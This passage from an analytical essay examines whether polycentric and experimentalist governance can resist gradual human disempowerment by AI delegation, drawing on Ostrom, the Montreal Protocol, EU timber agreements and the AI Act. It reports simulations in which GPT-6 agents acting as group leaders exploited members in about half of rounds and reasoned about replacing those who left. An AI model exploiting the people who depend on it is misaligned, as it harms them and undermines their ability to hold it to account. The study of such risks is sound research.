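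Little research examines how long polycentric systems last under pressure. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel, McGinnis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the existing studies and found that they largely fail to address how these systems change over time. We can therefore infer little from the evidence that small police departments did well in the 1970s about whether a polycentric system could survive decades of delegation to AI.

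### Is human influence a commons?

Human influence over institutions resembles a common-pool resource in one respect. Suppose a country has 20 million workers and one company replaces 1,000 of them with AI. The company keeps the whole saving, but the economy's reliance on human workers falls by only one part in 20,000. Every company can make the same calculation, as Hardin's herders did.

The comparison is weaker on who bears the loss. Fishers who take too much reduce their own future catch, so they have a reason to accept limits. The owners of an automated company may still be better off after every other company has automated too. The people who lose influence are mostly workers and citizens who had no part in the decision. If the owners eventually lost control as well, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would share the loss and the comparison would be closer. But they would have a reason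 to restrain themselves only if they believed they would lose control.

Three of Ostrom's eight principles have no real counterpart for human influence as a whole, and the other five have only a partial one.

| Principle | Counterpart for human influence over institutions |
|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | **None.** Nobody has agreed what counts as influence, and foreign companies can reduce it |
| 2. Fit | **Partial.** Rules can differ between hospitals and banks, but nobody can match what a company pays to the influence it removes |
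| 3. Participation | **Partial.** Voters and unions can change national rules, but not those of other countries |
| 4. Monitoring | **None.** Surveys count AI users, but nobody measures the influence that remains |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | **None.** Reducing human influence is not an offence, so there is nothing to punish |
| 6. Conflict resolution | **Partial.** Courts hear complaints about single decisions, often slowly |
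| 7. Recognition | **Partial.** Many states recognise unions, professions and local governments, but can limit their powers |
| 8. Nesting | **Partial.** Cities, states and the European Union form layers, but there is no global one |

The missing principles depend on one another. A community can't punish somebody for taking too much unless it can measure what they took, and it can't measure that without knowing what the resource is. A government could supply some of what is missing for particular kinds of decisions, for example with the corporate measure or the register of AI systems.

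The principles fit some smaller resources much better. Trained auditors are close to a common-pool resource, because firms can hire them away from whoever trained them. Licensing sets the boundaries, the audit scheme's levy makes firms contribute, the board gives people a say, and surprise tests provide monitoring. A government would still need to add a quick way to settle disputes and larger penalties for firms that repeatedly cheated. The same approach could work for court interpreters or experienced benefits caseworkers.

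*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the principles to the resources used to build and run AI. It treats data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy as five layers that communities could manage together. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but hosting it, checking it and defending its licence take work that people may leave to others. Existing examples include cooperatives that manage their members' data, publicly funded supercomputers and BigScience, a collaboration that produced an openly licensed language model.

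This approach has clearer boundaries and users than human influence does. A cooperative of hospitals could own the AI system trained on its patients' records and decide together which diagnoses to delegate, which would limit an outside company's power over them. But the members could vote to dismiss most of their doctors, so shared ownership of AI doesn't necessarily preserve human decisions. Garrido-Merchán also recognises that only a handful of companies and states control the machines needed for the most advanced models. A cooperative that rents those machines still depends on their owners.

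### Polycentric or merely fragmented

AI governance already has many centres, including national regulators, courts, standards bodies and AI companies. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked whether one international organisation would do better. A central body could have more political power and avoid duplicated work. But it might be slow and brittle, and it would have to choose between strict rules that few countries would accept and weak rules that most would. They thought a well-designed body could help, but locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue for now and recommended watching whether it was "self-organising or simply inadequate".

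That is close to the distinction between polycentric and fragmented governance. A self-organising system should show some signs of mutual adjustment, such as one regulator acting on another's findings, and have rules for settling disputes between regulators.

The European Union has both, at least in law. Under the AI Act, each member state appoints its own authorities to supervise AI systems, and their representatives meet on a European board. An authority that restricts a dangerous system must inform the others. If another state objects in time, the European Commission decides whether the restriction was justified. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so the shared rules cover some delegation to AI. Supervision is more centralised for the general-purpose models on which many other systems depend, because the Commission supervises them itself.

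This kind of adjustment happens under European data protection law, which has a similar structure. In January 2025 Italy's regulator ordered a block on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek over concerns about personal data. Regulators in Ireland and France asked the company for information, and in June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful. These regulators were protecting privacy, however, and a chatbot that handled personal data perfectly could still replace human judgement.

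The United States has independent centres of decision-making but less agreement about the rules between them. Several states have passed their own AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies can reasonably complain that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow. A national minimum standard could coexist with stricter state laws, as it has for some kinds of pollution. Cancelling the state laws without replacing them would remove centres that could notice a mistake in national policy.

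International AI governance is mostly fragmented. Countries borrow from one another's laws, but they have no common limits on delegation and no body to settle disputes about it. Companies and states also compete in ways that could push every centre towards more delegation.

Countries can improve on this without agreeing about AI in general. Health regulators in ten countries could use the same definition of a serious AI error, share reports within 30 days and agree on how to settle disputes about what caused an error. Each country would still decide which diagnoses to delegate to AI. The regulators would have local reasons to take part, as in Ostrom's example of cities and traffic, because another country's report could prevent deaths in their own hospitals.

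## Whether polycentric governance can withstand pressure to delegate to AI

Even if ten countries' health regulators shared every report of an AI error, nothing would stop their hospitals from replacing doctors. Each hospital might do so because the others had, and then having many independent centres would protect nobody. This objection to polycentric governance has four premises:

1. Delegating decisions to AI gives a centre an advantage.
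2. The centres compete with one another.
3. A centre that holds back loses ground.
4. No centre can stop the rest.

### How far the premises hold

Delegating to AI is likely to be profitable. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions than people about investments and supplies. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalent costs for AI.

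Delegation can also go expensively wrong, as Robodebt did. But *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites research finding that effective human oversight becomes prohibitively expensive as AI becomes more reliable. A reviewer who catches an error in one case out of 20 is probably worth a salary, but may not be if the rate falls to one in 20,000, and may also stop looking for errors.

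Competition puts direct pressure to delegate to AI on some centres, such as banks and armies, but not on others, such as courts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that a state that declines a superior military system may look irresponsible. Norwegian courts don't compete with Swedish ones for cases, so they face this pressure only indirectly, for example if Norwegian companies fall behind, pay less tax and leave the government with less to spend on judges.

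Falling behind competitors also has different consequences for different centres. A company with thin profits may go bankrupt, but a country that limited delegation and grew by 2% a year would be about 60% richer after 24 years. If a rival grew by 5% a year, its economy would double relative to the first country's over the same period. Whether that harmed the first country would depend on what the rival did with its greater power.

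A leader's restraint can even slow its followers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American AI companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less to steal. This applies much more to developing AI than to delegating decisions to it. If one bank keeps its loan officers, for example, other banks can still replace theirs with AI just as easily.

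The last premise follows from the centres' independence, unless their shared rules cover delegation. The objection is therefore strong for companies in open markets and rival armies, but weaker for courts, schools and public hospitals.

### Why promises among competitors tend to fail

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use a model of automation to explain why competitors' promises to one another to hold back tend to fail, even when keeping them would benefit every company.

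Suppose ten companies share a market. Replacing a worker with AI saves a company $30,000 a year, but the worker's lost wages reduce spending on the ten companies' products by $40,000. The company bears only a tenth of that loss, or $4,000, so it gains $26,000. If all ten companies replace a worker, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales, which leaves each $10,000 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leads to a worse result for everyone.

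Companies that know all this will still automate too much, because each one does better by automating no matter what the others do. They also can't easily check how much their rivals have automated. A pact among some companies would reduce its members' excess automation, but only a pact that included every company would remove it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals, which would be $36,000 here. A tax authority can demand payroll and purchasing records that a rival company can't.

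Their result is awkward for polycentric governance because over-automation grows with the number of companies. A monopolist would bear the whole $40,000, so it would keep the worker. More independent centres can therefore make over-automation worse.

The model also covers just part of gradual disempowerment, because the only harm it includes is lost sales. If companies sold mainly to the owners of AI, or to one another, they would lose few customers by dismissing workers. The recommended tax would then fall towards zero, even though people would have less influence over companies than before.

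### Pressure on every institution at once

Kulveit and colleagues argue that similar incentives affect AI companies and the other institutions that might restrain them, so restraint could fail without anyone planning it. AI companies resist some regulation to protect future profits, while states compete in AI research for economic and military advantage. People with close attachments to AI systems also have a reason to make such relationships more acceptable.

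Kulveit and colleagues also describe influence between institutions as "agnostic to human values". For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. Many governments later used taxes and advertising bans to reduce smoking. Influence worked in both directions, and the correction came from doctors, officials and voters who still had the power to insist on it.

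Checks may also fail together because they rely on the same human abilities. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that safeguards that are independent today would weaken together if people could no longer understand whoever governed them. The paper is about superintelligent AI with formal authority, so its argument applies less to today's loan software, which an auditor can test with sample applications.

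### Why limits on AI may be stopgaps

Kulveit and colleagues consider limits such as required human oversight, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and norms against overly autonomous AI. They expect these limits to be mostly stopgaps. Limits reduce what AI could produce, and the greater the reduction, the more people gain by evading the limits. They also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies could otherwise be the ones whose people have the least influence.

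A limit can become a heavier burden even if nobody changes it. Suppose a law requires a human review that costs $10 for each loan application, and the rest of the work costs $100. The review adds 10% to the cost. If AI cuts the other costs to $10, the same review doubles the total, and a bank that evades the law can process applications for half as much as one that complies.

There is good reason to expect growing pressure to delegate to AI, but some costly limits last. Many countries have banned child labour for generations while trading with countries that did not enforce a ban. Voters and unions defended those laws, and economic growth made them easier to afford. AI would probably make limits on delegation easier to afford too, but weaken the voters and unions who could defend them.

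Stopgaps can still be worth having. Kulveit and colleagues say they may be important steps towards more robust solutions. A rule that kept experienced loan officers in work for another ten years would leave a country with more choices when those years were over.

### Competition for residents and competition for capital

What the centres compete for also matters. Towns that compete for residents have a reason to treat them well, because a resident who leaves takes away work and taxes. Towns that compete for capital have a reason to please investors, which may or may not help residents. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, has used the taxes they pay to lower its tax rate on homes. Residents benefited because they vote, not because the data centres needed many of them. Competition for military power likewise gives a state a reason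 to look after its people only while it needs them as soldiers, workers or taxpayers.

Competition between towns for residents could also stop protecting those residents. Suppose a resident pays a town $4,000 a year in taxes and uses services that cost $3,000, so the town gains $1,000. If the resident loses their job to AI and the tax falls to $1,000, the town loses $2,000 a year. It would then save money if the resident left, so threatening to leave would no longer give the resident any leverage. American suburbs have long used zoning rules to keep out households likely to cost more than they pay.

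### How exit can keep a leader honest

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) works out when the threat that members will leave is enough to stop a leader from exploiting them. In the model, people can act alone or join a group whose leader makes decisions for them. The group shares a fixed cost equally, so each person's share falls as the group grows. Everyone except the leader also loses something by giving up control. The leader can exploit a member, gaining what the member loses. Members can't leave until a lock-in period ends, after which an exploited member leaves with some probability.

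Suppose the shared cost is 12 per round and the loss of control is 8. The leader gains 1.5 per round by exploiting one member, who leaves after the lock-in with probability 0.5. After each round, the arrangement continues with probability 0.9.

Somebody acting alone pays 12. A member of a group of two pays half the shared cost and loses 8 in control, which makes 14, so joining isn't worthwhile. In a group of three the total is 4 + 8 = 12, the same as acting alone. In general, the smallest group worth joining has

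cost ÷ (cost − loss of control) = 12 ÷ (12 − 8) = 3 people.

In larger groups, each member's share of the cost is smaller, but the leader also loses less when a member leaves. When one person leaves a group of three, the leader's share of the cost rises from 4 to 6. In a group of six, it rises only from 2 to 2.4. The leader weighs the expected cost of losing a member, over all future rounds, against the gain from exploitation before the member can leave.

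| Group size | Member's total cost per round | Leader's expected loss, one-round lock-in | Leader's expected loss, five-round lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 27 | 17.7 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 7 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 30 | 8.4 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| **Leader's gain from exploiting one member** | | **1.5** | **6.1** |

Exit protects members when the leader's expected loss is at least as large as the gain. For a group of *m* people and a lock-in of *L* rounds, this means

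*m* × (*m* − 1) ≤ (0.5 × 12 × 0.9^*L*) ÷ (1.5 × (1 − 0.9^*L*)).

For a one-round lock-in, the right-hand side is 36, so the largest safe group has six people, and groups of three to six are both safe and worth joining. For a five-round lock-in, it is about 5.8, so the largest safe group has two people. Nobody gains by joining a group that small, so no group is both safe and worth joining.

Suppose 30 people all want to delegate, with a one-round lock-in. They need at least five groups, because no safe group has more than six people, and they can have at most ten. A single group of 30 would be the most efficient, but its leader would barely notice one departure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues prove more generally that if everyone delegates and they don't all fit in one safe group, individual exit can keep leaders honest only if there are several leaders.

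This gives polycentric governance an advantage beyond local knowledge and backup, since the leader of a small group has more reason to keep each member. It also suggests that a town should prefer a one-year contract for an AI system to a ten-year one. But the proof shows only which arrangements could work, not that people will find or keep them. It also leaves out courts and auditors, which could make larger groups safe.

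### Simulations with AI agents

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations of the game, each with 30 AI agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, the smaller of two OpenAI models they used. Each simulation lasted 20 periods of five rounds, and agents could change groups only between periods. With the costs they chose, groups of three to seven should have been safe and worth joining. Half the simulations began with one leader in charge of everyone, and the other half with 30 independent agents.

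At least two groups of three to seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, and this happened in every simulation. But the groups didn't last. They grew because larger groups were cheaper, sometimes to as many as 14 agents, then lost members whom their leaders had exploited. After the first period, members were exploited in 53% of their rounds in simulations that began with one leader, and in 42% in those that began with independent agents. Leaders took nearly all the savings from sharing costs. In the simulations that began with one leader, members did slightly worse overall than they would have alone.

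The equations assume that a leader never replaces a lost member. Exploited members did always leave, but they often got the chance to return, and leaders could recruit others. To see how much the choice of model mattered, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues gave 1,988 of Luna's decisions about exploitation to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol chose to exploit additional members in 42% of these cases, compared with 32% for Luna. Where only Sol did so, its explanations mostly concerned replacing anyone who left, while Luna's mostly concerned the higher costs that would follow. These explanations may not show what caused the decisions.

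The simulations are weak evidence about how people would behave. The agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff and couldn't warn one another about a bad leader. In the Colombian forest experiment, by contrast, talking helped villagers restrain themselves. But the simulations show that having several leaders to choose from doesn't guarantee good treatment, especially when leaders can easily replace the people who leave.

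### When the leader no longer needs members

The model assumes that every member helps the leader by sharing the cost, but AI could make the leader less dependent on that help. Suppose AI did so much of the members' work that the leader lost only a quarter as much as before when a member left. With a one-round lock-in, the largest safe group would fall from six people to three. If the loss fell below a sixth of its original size, no group would be both safe and worth joining. If the leader needed no members at all, the threat of exit would not restrain the leader, however short the lock-in.

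Rival leaders would give people somewhere else to go only if some of those leaders still wanted members. If every company had stopped hiring, having a hundred companies would protect workers no better than having one. The protection that exit offers therefore depends on implicit alignment, which polycentric governance can't replace.

Exit also requires people to notice that something is wrong. Rost points out that delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the result and take back their authority. If decisions became so hard to understand that an exploited member left only 8% of the time instead of 50%, again no group would be both safe and worth joining.

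AI might also make people need leaders less. If it reduced the burden of acting alone from 12 to 7, nobody would give up control worth 8 to join a group. The personal AI representatives Greenblatt proposes could do this for legal advice or bookkeeping. They would help much less with an army or an electricity grid, which people can't run individually.

### Anthropic's decision to hold back

Some companies have held back without waiting for their rivals. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting it, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very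 substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on AI progress was probably small. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continued in the meantime.

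The six-week delay applied only to developing AI, so Anthropic's customers could keep delegating decisions to its existing models throughout. A second promise is closer to a limit on delegation. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by about four months. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

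Critics wanted Anthropic to slow down much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. But the six-week delay does show that a company can voluntarily give up some of its lead. It probably couldn't do so often, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead.

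*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how restraint might spread through a "Race to the Top". New employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, and those companies become more interested in it. Polycentric governance relies on this kind of mutual adjustment. The evidence calls for some caution because it is an executive's account of the company's own influence. The mechanism also depends on AI companies competing for researchers, so it would weaken if AI did most of the research.

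Amodei also wants legislation, including rules on the pace of development, and wants the United States and China to coordinate. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, similarly told Fortune (2026) that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across all the leading companies. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he expects an international agreement to be necessary.

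### Which remedies need a central authority

A common minimum rule sets a standard that every centre must meet and leaves each free to do more. A country could require every bank to employ people who can reverse a refused loan. Because all its banks would pay for this, none would lose business to another domestic bank by complying. The rule would need inspections, and penalties large enough to make violations unprofitable. In the example of the ten companies, each gains $26,000 by breaking a promise. If inspectors caught half of the violations, the fine would have to exceed $52,000. In *From Firms to Computation*, Harré (2025) similarly treats rules such as Elinor Ostrom's graduated sanctions as ways to change what competitors gain from cooperating.

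Harré adds that competition between groups often rewards cooperation, even when competition within a group rewards selfishness. Each hospital might save money by dismissing doctors, but a country whose hospitals all kept enough doctors would cope better if a widely used AI system failed. This would strengthen support for a rule setting a minimum number of doctors, but only if such failures happened often enough for voters to remember them.

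A national government can enforce a minimum rule at home, but a rule between countries requires a treaty, and nobody can force a powerful state to sign one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that rivals might agree because fully autonomous weapons could pursue military goals without human compassion, so a state may prefer that people keep authority over its enemy's weapons. Each side would still want proof that the other had complied, but inspectors would find it much harder to check who controls a weapon's software than to count missiles.

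Professional norms can also partly limit delegation to AI without a government. Hila (2026) argues in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* that when people accept AI output without checking it, each may benefit while the standards they all rely on decline. Hila thinks shared norms could reduce this by giving people obligations to one another. A medical association, for example, could expel doctors who signed AI diagnoses without reading them. This works best where the association controls who may practise, which usually requires a law.

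Liability makes whoever delegates a decision pay for the damage it causes. Injured people can bring their own cases, so liability requires courts but doesn't require an agency to approve each use of AI in advance. It would discourage careless delegation but might not preserve human influence. If an AI system made half as many medical errors as doctors, a hospital that switched to it would pay less compensation, so liability would encourage the hospital to dismiss its doctors.

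Purchasing conditions require no central authority, since a city or a group of hospitals can refuse to buy from companies that have no staff able to take over from their AI systems. Governments in rich countries spend about an eighth of national income on goods and services, so together they could have a large effect. But if keeping such staff raised a company's total costs by 5%, and the government accounted for a fifth of its sales, the company would have to charge the government about 25% more to recover the cost from those contracts alone. It might instead set up a small, well-staffed division for public customers and automate everything else.

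Border measures are meant to protect companies that follow strict rules from foreign rivals that don't. The European Union charges importers of steel, cement and some other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. It can do this without a world government because it controls access to its market. A similar charge on delegation to AI would be much harder to calculate. A simpler measure would require any bank that lends to a country's residents, wherever it is based, to let a human overturn an AI's loan refusals. That would protect the country's borrowers, and its banks in the home market, but not its exporters or its army.

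Collective exit needs no authority over the centres, and in the delegation model it is far more powerful than leaving alone. If all five members left the leader of a group of six, the leader's cost would rise from 2 to 12 per round. With a one-round lock-in, even a 2% chance of this would deter the leader from exploiting one of them. The five could also form a new group with little increase in their costs. Four of them would each have a cost of 10.4 per round instead of 10, and the fifth, as the new leader, would have a cost of only 2.4.

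People have to organise to withhold their work, and each may hope that others will take the risk. A government can make organising easier by protecting the right to strike, or much harder by banning unions. But even well-organised workers would have no leverage over a leader who didn't need their work. Unions and professional associations would therefore do best to negotiate limits on delegation to AI now, while a walkout would still close a hospital.

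## Experimentalist governance: common goals, local trials and revision

Experimentalist governance is a procedure for comparing how different rules work in different places and acting on the results. A union that negotiates limits on AI now has to guess which limits will work. For instance, nobody knows whether radiologists keep their skills better by checking every AI diagnosis or by reading one X-ray in ten without AI. Two hospitals could try one rule each, but neither would learn much if they measured different things or never compared results.

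### The four steps

The legal scholar Charles Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin developed the idea largely by studying the European Union. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define it as a repeating cycle:

1. **Common goals.** Central and local bodies, together with outside groups that have a stake, agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress. Both are provisional.
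2. **Local discretion.** Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way.
3. **Reporting and peer review.** In return for this freedom, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare them with the results of other methods.
4. **Revision.** The participants change the goals, the measures and their own procedures in response to what the review found.

A country's hospitals might agree, for example, to keep radiologists who can work without AI, and to test them every year on the same set of X-rays. Each hospital would choose its own rule for checking AI diagnoses. Overdevest and Zeitlin add that a local body making poor progress must show how it is improving, using what its peers have learned. If the scores were good everywhere but patients still couldn't find a doctor to explain a diagnosis, the hospitals would add a goal to address that.

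Experimentalist governance gives polycentric governance a working procedure. Independent centres may adjust to one another, but they need not explain what they did or why. De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, contrast their approach with Elinor Ostrom's commons, where local knowledge often stays unspoken and there is almost no central body. In an experimentalist system, local bodies must justify their results by agreed measures, and a central body collects the information and organises the reviews. The procedure also goes further than Lindblom's small steps, because officials compare several methods at once and can change the goal.

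### Conditions and the penalty default

Sabel and Zeitlin expect the cycle to suit situations where people can only find out which means work by trying them, and where power is spread too widely for any single actor to impose a solution.

Both conditions hold for much of gradual disempowerment. But the participants also need some agreement on goals, and De Burca and colleagues think the cycle is unlikely to thrive amid serious conflict over who gains and who loses. It is therefore better suited to deciding how a hospital should maintain its doctors' skills than to deciding who should own the profits from AI.

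Even people who share a goal may prefer to let others do the work. Many experimentalist systems therefore rely on a *penalty default*, a harsh fallback rule that takes effect if the parties don't cooperate. A regulator might tell ten banks that it will ban AI from refusing loans unless they agree by June on a way to review its refusals. The regulator doesn't have to know the best method of review, as long as the banks would rather look for one than accept the ban.

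### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known example of experimentalist governance. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, Sabel and David Victor argue that climate negotiators took the treaty as their model but left out the mechanisms that made it work.

Governments wanted to stop the damage to the ozone layer, and as a first step they agreed to halve their use of the main chemicals responsible by 1998. They had not agreed on how great the danger was, when substitutes would be ready, or whether half was the right amount.

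Committees then worked on one industry at a time, such as refrigeration or firefighting. Their working groups visited factories, followed pilot projects and judged whether a substitute was good enough for general use. If it wasn't, the industry could get an exemption or more time. Asthma inhalers, for example, used ozone-depleting gases to propel the medicine. The committee consulted doctors, drug companies and manufacturers country by country to find safe substitutes and set a timetable. Once companies had invented alternatives, it warned the industry that a ban on the old inhalers was coming.

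Governments met regularly to adjust the schedule and add chemicals. The secretariat had only six to eight programme officers and mostly passed on information. Rich countries paid nearly all of the poorer countries' costs, including training for local officials. The penalty default consisted mainly of trade measures. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and powerful governments threatened sanctions against those that undermined it.

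*Governing the Invisible Commons* (Epstein, Pérez and colleagues) reports that production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals fell rapidly, and that scientists expect ozone to return to its normal range towards the end of this century. The treaty's parties also corrected a mistake, though slowly. Industry had replaced the old chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer, but some of which warm the climate thousands of times more per molecule than carbon dioxide. In 2016, 29 years after the original treaty, governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (Third Bit, *Lessons from Ozone*, 2026).

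Thompson and Beck called the ozone hole a tame problem. That describes the goal better than the means, since nobody knew in 1987 which substitutes would work. A stronger objection is that the opposition was weak. Battistoni points out in *We Need Political, Not Technological, Innovation* that a few companies made the chemicals and that the substitutes were more profitable for them. The industry was worth about $2.2 billion a year, while oil and gas companies earned about $2.5 trillion in 2019. DuPont, the most visible producer, earned most of its money from other products and broke with other producers to demand a phase-out. An AI company has less reason to do this, because delegation is a large part of what it sells.

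### How the European timber agreements stalled

The European Union's campaign against illegal logging had all the parts of the cycle, but most of it stalled. From 2003 the EU offered voluntary agreements to timber-exporting countries. Each country would define legal timber with its own companies and campaigners, build a system for tracking it, and review progress with the EU in a joint committee. Once the system worked, the country could issue licences that let its timber into Europe without further legality checks. The penalty default was a separate regulation that banned illegal timber from the EU market and made importers investigate the origin of anything without a licence.

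According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Fitness Check on Regulation (EU) No 995/2010* (2021), only one of the 15 countries involved, Indonesia, had a working licence system after more than 15 years. Licensed products made up 3% of the EU's timber imports in 2018.

Liberia's agreement took effect in December 2013, and licences were due by 2014. The joint committee kept meeting, noticed that the work was late, and moved the date to 2017 and then to 2020. Later the two sides considered December 2026, but the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the termination of the Voluntary Partnership* (2025) called even that date unrealistic. The European Parliament approved ending the agreement in June 2026. Of ten such agreements, Fern's *As the EU terminates the EU-Liberia Voluntary Partnership Agreement* (2026) counts it as the second to end in two years.

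The reviews detected the delay, but their main result was a new deadline. Liberia got more time because it was late, whereas under the Montreal Protocol an industry got more time when a committee found that it had no adequate substitute for a particular use.

The fallback rule was also weaker. Some EU countries checked imports less strictly than others, and importers tried to bring risky timber in through them. The Commission's analysis suggests that the regulation may have cut illegal imports by 12 to 29%. But exports from several countries with known illegal logging grew, which gave their governments little reason to sign an agreement. A tougher penalty might not have been enough for countries with corrupt or understaffed forest services. In Fern's *Celebrating the fruits of the EU-Ghana partnership on illegal logging*, an EU official says that what matters most is a partner government's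 political commitment, which the EU can't supply.

### What the AI Act provides so far

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) likens the structure of the EU's AI Act to experimentalist governance. Of the Act's common goals, effective human oversight is the most relevant to gradual disempowerment. Providers must design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess claims for public benefits, so that people can understand the systems' limits, avoid relying on them too readily, and override or stop them. Employers and agencies that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

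The duty is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It doesn't require people to make the decisions, and it sets no limit on how many cases one person may review in a day. An agency could therefore comply while its staff slowly lost the ability to decide cases themselves.

It also does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for most high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. It also gave each member state an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to set up at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where a company can test an AI system with a regulator's advice.

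| Step | What the Act provides | What existed in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common goals | Broad duties, including human oversight | The duties, but few agreed measures of success |
| Local discretion | Companies and agencies choose how to comply | Wide discretion, partly because technical standards are late |
| Reporting and peer review | Incident reports, sandbox reports and a board of national representatives | Pilot projects, with no routine comparison of methods |
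| Revision | Yearly checks of the list of high-risk uses, and fuller evaluations from 2028 | One major amendment, made before most of the evidence existed |

Buscemi and colleagues describe two pilots that show how local learning might begin. In one, a Luxembourg bank tested its customer chatbot for bias with more than 100 challenges written by its customer service staff. The tests found no overt discrimination, but the chatbot refused some questions from members of one community while answering similar questions from others. The bank decided to fix this, but it had no duty to tell other banks, which may have the same fault.

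In the other pilot, an Italian start-up tested an AI agent that helps companies assess privacy risks. The agent's performance differed enough between English, Italian and French that testing it in only one language would have been misleading. The start-up had to pay for the tests, which limited their scale, so sandboxes could produce evidence mostly about companies that can afford large tests. Legal experts from an EU project stood in for the regulator and planned to pass this finding upwards.

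Both pilots examined how well the AI behaved but didn't measure whether staff could still do the work without it, which matters more for gradual disempowerment. Buscemi and colleagues also cite a review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to participating companies improved regulation more widely.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, defend some of the Act's vagueness. They argue that companies and regulators learn by working out together what a broad duty means, and that fixing its meaning too early would stop this. That is reasonable as long as somebody collects what they learn. They describe the Commission as the only body that can adapt the rules, although Parliament and member states have to approve changes to the Act itself. A finding from one bank would have to pass through several organisations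 before it changed anything.

The postponement somewhat resembles the moving deadlines in Liberia. Late standards were a real reason for delay, since companies would have struggled to comply without them. But the Act as passed in 2024 calls for a fuller evaluation of the high-risk categories by August 2028, when most of the high-risk duties will have applied for only eight months. That evaluation will probably contain little evidence on whether human oversight works.

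### Learning from different school rules

American schools have plenty of local discretion. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that the two largest districts announced restrictions on generative AI in September. New York City banned it for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. Other districts still allow it, so several policies are being tried at once.

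So far this variation has produced very little evidence. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52, or about 3%, could test cause and effect. Neither using AI for explanations or practice nor having it do the work helped students consistently, but they generally learned more from the first use than the second, and a complete ban rules out both.

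Comparing New York's results with those of Los Angeles wouldn't help much, because the cities have different pupils, teachers and state tests. Similar schools in the same city would be the best comparison group, but a rule that covers every school in a district leaves none to compare. New York could lift its ban in 50 middle schools chosen by lottery and keep it in 50 others. After two years, pupils in both groups would write an essay and check a flawed argument, both without AI. Many would have used AI at home, so the trial would measure the effect of the school rule, which is what a school board needs to know, and not the effect of AI itself.

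Other districts could use the same test and meet each year to compare results, which would give them common goals and peer review as well as discretion. Parents might object to a lottery, but it is hard to say which group is worse off when nobody knows which rule is better.

### A trial in 80 benefits offices

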